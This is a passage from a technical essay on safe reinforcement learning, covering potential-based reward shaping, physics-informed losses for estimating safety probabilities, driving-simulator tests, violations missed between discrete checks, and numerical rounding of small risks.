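The usual remedy for rare rewards is reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way, but a careless addition can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. If every step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forwards gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going round in circles for ever earns more points than reaching the goal. In a similar experiment published in 1998, a simulated cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around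 its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a potential Φ(s) to every state, and each move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

A step back now takes away what a step forwards gave. Without discounting, the extra rewards in an episode with states $s_0, \dots, s_N$ add up to

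$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\bigl(\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\bigr) = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ can change how policies rank, whereas the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot because it is the same for every policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them from a state with potential 0 are 1,000 and 110, so the agent prefers the worse one. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops prevents this. This includes episodes that stop because time has run out, so for a safety problem the potential must be 0 both at a violation and at the horizon.

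The first-violation cost turns out to be an example of such shaping. Take the reward at the horizon and set Φ = 1 while the episode is running and Φ = 0 once it has ended:

| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with steps left | 0 | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Safe, at the horizon | 1 | 0 − 1 | 0 |

The last column is the negative of the first-violation cost. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a potential leads to the same updates as using that potential as the initial estimates. Starting the estimates at 1 and penalising the first violation are a special case of this equivalence.

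A better potential would be a rough guess of the safety probability from each state. If the guess were exact, the shaped value of every state would be 0, and the agent would only have to look one step ahead. The learner is still trying to find this probability, so the guess has to come from elsewhere, such as a simplified model.

### A differential equation for the safety probability

Hoshino and Nakahira use a model of the system differently. Their algorithm keeps the reward at the horizon, which is exact by their Proposition 1, and trains the network to satisfy an equation that the safety probability must obey.

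Their system moves in continuous time. In one dimension, and over a short time Δt, the state x moves by g(x, a)Δt, where g is the drift under action a, plus a random push with mean zero and variance σ²Δt. Let v(t, x) be the best achievable probability of staying safe for a remaining time t. A system that is not at the edge of the safe set will almost certainly survive a very short time, so v(t, x) equals the average of v(t − Δt, X′) over the next state X′ under the best action. For small Δt, this average is

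$$v - \Delta t\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} + \Delta t\, g\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x} + \frac{\sigma^2\Delta t}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2}.$$

The second derivative remains because the square of the random push averages σ²Δt, which is as large as the other terms. Subtracting v and dividing by Δt gives the partial differential equation

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = \max_a\left\{ g(x,a)\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2}\right\}.$$

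With several state variables, the equation has drift and noise terms for each. Control theorists call it a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, and it is the continuous-time version of the Bellman equation for the safety probability.

The equation alone does not determine v, since any constant satisfies it. Two boundary conditions determine v. It is 1 at every safe state when no time is left, and 0 at the edge of the safe set at all times. These conditions conflict at the edge when no time is left, so v jumps there from 1 to 0 and has no derivative.

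Hoshino and Nakahira therefore smooth the reward. Let $C_\epsilon$ contain the states at least a distance ϵ from the unsafe region. A system that is safe at the horizon then earns

$$l_\epsilon(x) = \max\left\{1 - \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, C_\epsilon)}{\epsilon},\ 0\right\}$$

instead of 1. With ϵ = 0.1, a state that is 0.03 from a straight edge earns 0.3. The smoothed reward is never more than the original one, so its exact value slightly understates the safety probability, and the difference disappears as ϵ goes to 0. This version of $l_\epsilon$ still has kinks. If it is differentiable as well, the equation holds in the ordinary sense, and standard software can compute the network's derivatives.

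Training minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_D + w_P\,L_P + w_B\,L_B.$$

- $L_D$ is the usual DQN loss, the squared difference between the estimate and its target on stored transitions.
- $L_P$, the physics loss, is the average squared difference between the two sides of the differential equation at randomly chosen states and times, using the action that the network currently rates highest.
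- $L_B$, the boundary loss, is the average squared error at randomly chosen points where the boundary conditions give the correct value.

The last two parts need no experience. The network can learn that v is 0 at the edge without the agent going there, and the equation carries this information to neighbouring states. But these parts need g and σ, so the designer must know how the system moves.

### The two-dimensional test

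Hoshino and Nakahira tested the algorithm on a system with drift

$$\left(-x_1^3 - x_2,\quad x_1 + x_2 + a\right)$$

and independent noise of strength 0.2 in each variable. The safe set contains the states with $|x_2| < 1$, and the horizon is 2.0 time units. The point (0, 0) is an unstable equilibrium, meaning that without control the system moves away from it after any small push. The agent can choose between five actions, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. From some starting points it has little chance. At (1.5, 0.9), for instance, even the action −1 leaves $x_2$ drifting outwards at a rate of 1.4, with the edge only 0.1 away.

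The network had three hidden layers of 32 units, with weights $w_P = 0.01$ and $w_B = 1$. Over eight repeats, a plain DQN often failed to find a safe policy. The average return, which estimates the safety probability, rose after fewer samples with the physics loss, especially early in training. The resulting policy was safer than a conventional controller designed from the known equations.

A third version kept the boundary loss but left out the physics loss. The physics loss matters most when training episodes are shorter than the horizon. Shorter episodes contain fewer violations, which is an advantage if the agent practises on a real machine. Hoshino and Nakahira cut the episodes to 1.5 or 1.0 time units but still had the network estimate the probability of staying safe for 2.0. This made the estimates much less accurate when the network was trained with only the boundary loss, but with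 both losses they stayed accurate when checked against simulation at 100 points.

The comparison leaves out a simpler way to extend the horizon. The system's dynamics don't depend on how much time is left, so a transition recorded with 0.5 time units left is just as valid with 1.7 left. A DQN could learn about the longer horizon without the physics loss or a model by relabelling its stored transitions with different times and adjusting the rewards. The physics loss would still have an advantage in states the agent never visits.

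The comparison with reward shaping is also limited. Hoshino and Nakahira gave a DQN an extra reward of $0.05\,(1 - x_2^2)$ at each step, which is largest in the middle of the safe set. Their own method learned about as quickly without the extra reward. But this reward is a bonus for being in a state rather than a difference between potentials, so the result of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

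For example, suppose an episode has 20 steps and any failure happens at the last one. Policy A keeps $x_2$ near 0 and is safe with probability 0.8. Policy B keeps $x_2$ near 0.7 and is safe with probability 0.95. A earns about 20 · 0.05 = 1 in bonuses, and B earns about 0.51. Their total returns are 1.80 and 1.46, so A ranks first although it fails four times as often. If the same quantity were used as a potential, with the value 0 at the end of the episode, it would change both returns equally when the two policies start from the same state.

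The published comparison covers only early training and measures performance by the safety probability, so it would not reveal any harm the bonus does to the final policy. It shows that the physics loss can replace one plausible bonus as a source of early guidance, but it does not compare the physics loss with a good potential.

The test system has two state variables and known dynamics, so an engineer could solve the equation on a grid. The method is therefore only useful if it works on larger systems. It also needs a well-chosen physics weight, $w_P$. Hoshino and Nakahira report that training became unstable when $w_P$ was too large, because the algorithm relied too heavily on the actions that the network currently rated highest. They had to reduce the weight to 0.005 for episodes of 1.5 time units and 0.003 for episodes of 1.0.

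### Larger tests

*Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (Hoshino, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the algorithm to a car in the CARLA driving simulator. Fifteen numbers described the car and the road ahead, and a sixteenth gave the time left. The agent chose between 25 combinations of steering and throttle. The throttle never went below 60%, because a stationary car is trivially safe.

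In the first task, the car had to stay within one metre of the lane's centre for up to five seconds. Average returns converged after about 20,000 episodes, and the trained agents took the corner safely when they started near the centre of the road. But the agents learned different safety probabilities, so these values were not reliable.

In the second task, the car entered a corner on a racing circuit at 30 metres per second with its tail already sliding. The result depended strongly on the learning rate. At the lowest of four rates, the return dropped to zero in six of eight runs. A few runs at the best rate also collapsed, and the plotted average excludes them. The researchers selected the agent that behaved best in simulation. In 20 test drives, it took the corner without hitting the edge of the track. It had learned only from rewards of 0 and 1.

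The physics loss used a simplified car model that ignored the noise and the motion of the road points ahead. The agent still learned a useful policy, so it does not need an exact model, although errors in the equation may have contributed to the unreliable probabilities. The racing results compare learning rates, not algorithms, so they do not show how much the physics loss contributed.

In August 2026, Hoshino and Nakahira published a successor based on TD3, *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*. It starts with the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and gradually adds the physics and boundary losses. A one-dimensional test shows why the order matters. The agent has to push a randomly moving point to 2 or beyond within two time units, and the exact answer is known. The test compares three methods, with ten runs of each.

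| Method | Runs with a good policy | Error of the learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | 10 of 10 | larger |
| Equation and boundary conditions alone | 4 of 10 | small in the 4 successful runs |
| TD3 first, then the equation | 10 of 10 | small |

The six failed runs satisfied the equation and the boundary conditions about as well as the successful ones. Their networks had learned nearly constant functions, and constants satisfy the equation. A network can also nearly satisfy the boundary conditions by staying near 0 almost everywhere and rising steeply just before the target, where few of the random test points fall. The failures showed up only in the transitions of simulated trajectories, where the estimates before and after a step did not match.

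The paper also proves that small errors in the equation and at the boundary limit how far the learned value can be above the best achievable probability, and how far it can be from the probability under the learned policy. The failed runs can be consistent with this bound because it depends on how steep the functions involved can be, and it may be too loose to rule out a wrong answer for a network with a sudden rise. The paper gives no numerical value for the constant in the bound, so the bound does not certify a particular network.

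The larger test was a drifting car with seven state variables plus the time left. Conventional grid methods are usually limited to four or five dimensions. The car had to reach a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. TD3 first trained for five million updates, with the car starting close to the drift and later further away. The physics and boundary losses were phased in over the next ten million updates, and an AI coding agent chose their weights after each batch of runs. Raising the weights too quickly made the policy worse and sometimes produced an almost constant value function again.

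Measured against simulation, the estimated probability had a mean squared error of 0.0657 and 0.0636 for two versions of TD3 alone, and 0.0586 at the end of physics-informed training. The improvement came mainly from states far from those TD3 had visited, and near its trajectories TD3 alone was more accurate. The typical error after physics-informed training was about 0.24 (the square root of 0.0586). The network's estimates therefore show roughly where the car can recover, but they are too inaccurate to distinguish a failure probability of 0.01 from one of 0.1.

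Physics-informed training can also produce one network that estimates risk for many systems. *Neural Spline Operators for Risk Quantification in Stochastic Systems* (2025), which Nakahira co-wrote, uses convection–diffusion equations that describe safety probabilities. Its networks take a system's dynamics as an input, and the paper reports large reductions in computing time, including on high-dimensional systems with several agents.

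### Violations between checks

The differential equation describes a system that must be safe at every moment, but a DQN receives only the states at the end of each step. If a drone flies at 10 metres per second and the software checks its position ten times per second, the drone moves a metre between checks. It could pass through a pole 30 centimetres thick without the software recording a violation.

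Noise has the same effect, because the state can cross the edge and return before the next check. Suppose a state starts 0.5 from the edge and moves for 2.0 time units with no drift and noise of strength 0.2. The table shows how much of the failure probability the checks detect.

| Time between checks | Detected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (one check at the end) | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | about 5.8% |
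| 0.01 | about 7.0% |
| Continuous checking | 7.7% |

A single check at the end finds exactly half of the failures, because a state that has reached the edge is equally likely to end up on either side of it. The error is roughly proportional to the square root of the time between checks, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many checks.

This also makes the two parts of the physics-informed loss conflict. With steps of 0.1, the DQN part would pull the estimate in this example towards 5.8% and the physics part towards 7.7%. In 2024, Hoshino and Nakahira assumed that the two probabilities agree in the limit of short steps. In their 2026 paper, they proved convergence for a smoothed reward under regularity conditions, but did not say how short the steps have to be.

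For simple noise, a formula can fill the gaps. If the state is at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from a straight edge at two successive checks, and the drift and noise are constant in between, the probability that it crossed the edge unseen is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\,d_1 d_2}{\sigma^2\,\Delta t}\right).$$

With σ = 0.2, Δt = 0.1 and both distances equal to 0.05, this probability is 0.29. Subtracting it from one gives a survival probability for the step, which the learner can use to scale its target, as in the conversion that treats survival as a discount. For a vehicle with a known top speed, a safety margin around each obstacle is a cruder alternative. Simply shortening the steps makes learning harder, because with steps a tenth as long, the reward has to travel back through ten times as many of them and errors have ten times as many chances to add up.

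### Rounding near 0 and near 1

Shorter steps also make the risk per step smaller, until the computer rounds the probability of surviving a step to 1. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 · 10⁻⁸ apart, so 1 − 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1. A system with a failure risk of 10⁻⁸ per step fails within a million steps with probability 0.01, but a program that multiplies the rounded survival probabilities gets a failure probability of exactly 0. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural network training, even 0.999 rounds to 1.

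The format can store the risk itself, 10⁻⁸, to seven digits, so a program should store failure probabilities instead of safety probabilities. Many networks produce a number z and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In 32 bits, this rounds to 1 for every z above about 17. The failure probability, 1/(1 + eᶻ), remains accurate if the program computes it directly from z instead of subtracting a rounded safety probability from 1.

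Adding up tiny risks can still go wrong. A 32-bit running total that grows by 10⁻⁸ at a time gets stuck at 0.25, where the next addition is too small to change it. Long sums therefore need 64 bits. For a known sequence of risks $h_k$, the failure probability is

$$F = 1 - \exp\left(\sum_k \ln(1-h_k)\right).$$

Most numerical libraries have `log1p`, which computes ln(1 − h) without first rounding 1 − h, and `expm1`, which similarly avoids rounding before the final subtraction.

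Very small safety probabilities cause the opposite problem, known as underflow. The value of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 3.5 · 10⁻⁴⁴, below the smallest normal 32-bit number, about 1.2 · 10⁻³⁸. Some processors replace such a number with 0. Others store it with fewer significant digits, so repeated multiplication by 0.999 stops shrinking the result at about 7 · 10⁻⁴³, where each product rounds back to the same number, and the final value is about 20 times too large.

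Storing the logarithm, about −100, avoids this underflow. When the next state is random, the program must still average the probabilities rather than their logarithms, or the Jensen gap returns. Underflow rarely matters for a finished controller, since nobody would use one with so little chance of staying safe. It can matter early in training, when the safety probabilities of two bad policies both round to 0 and the learner cannot rank them.
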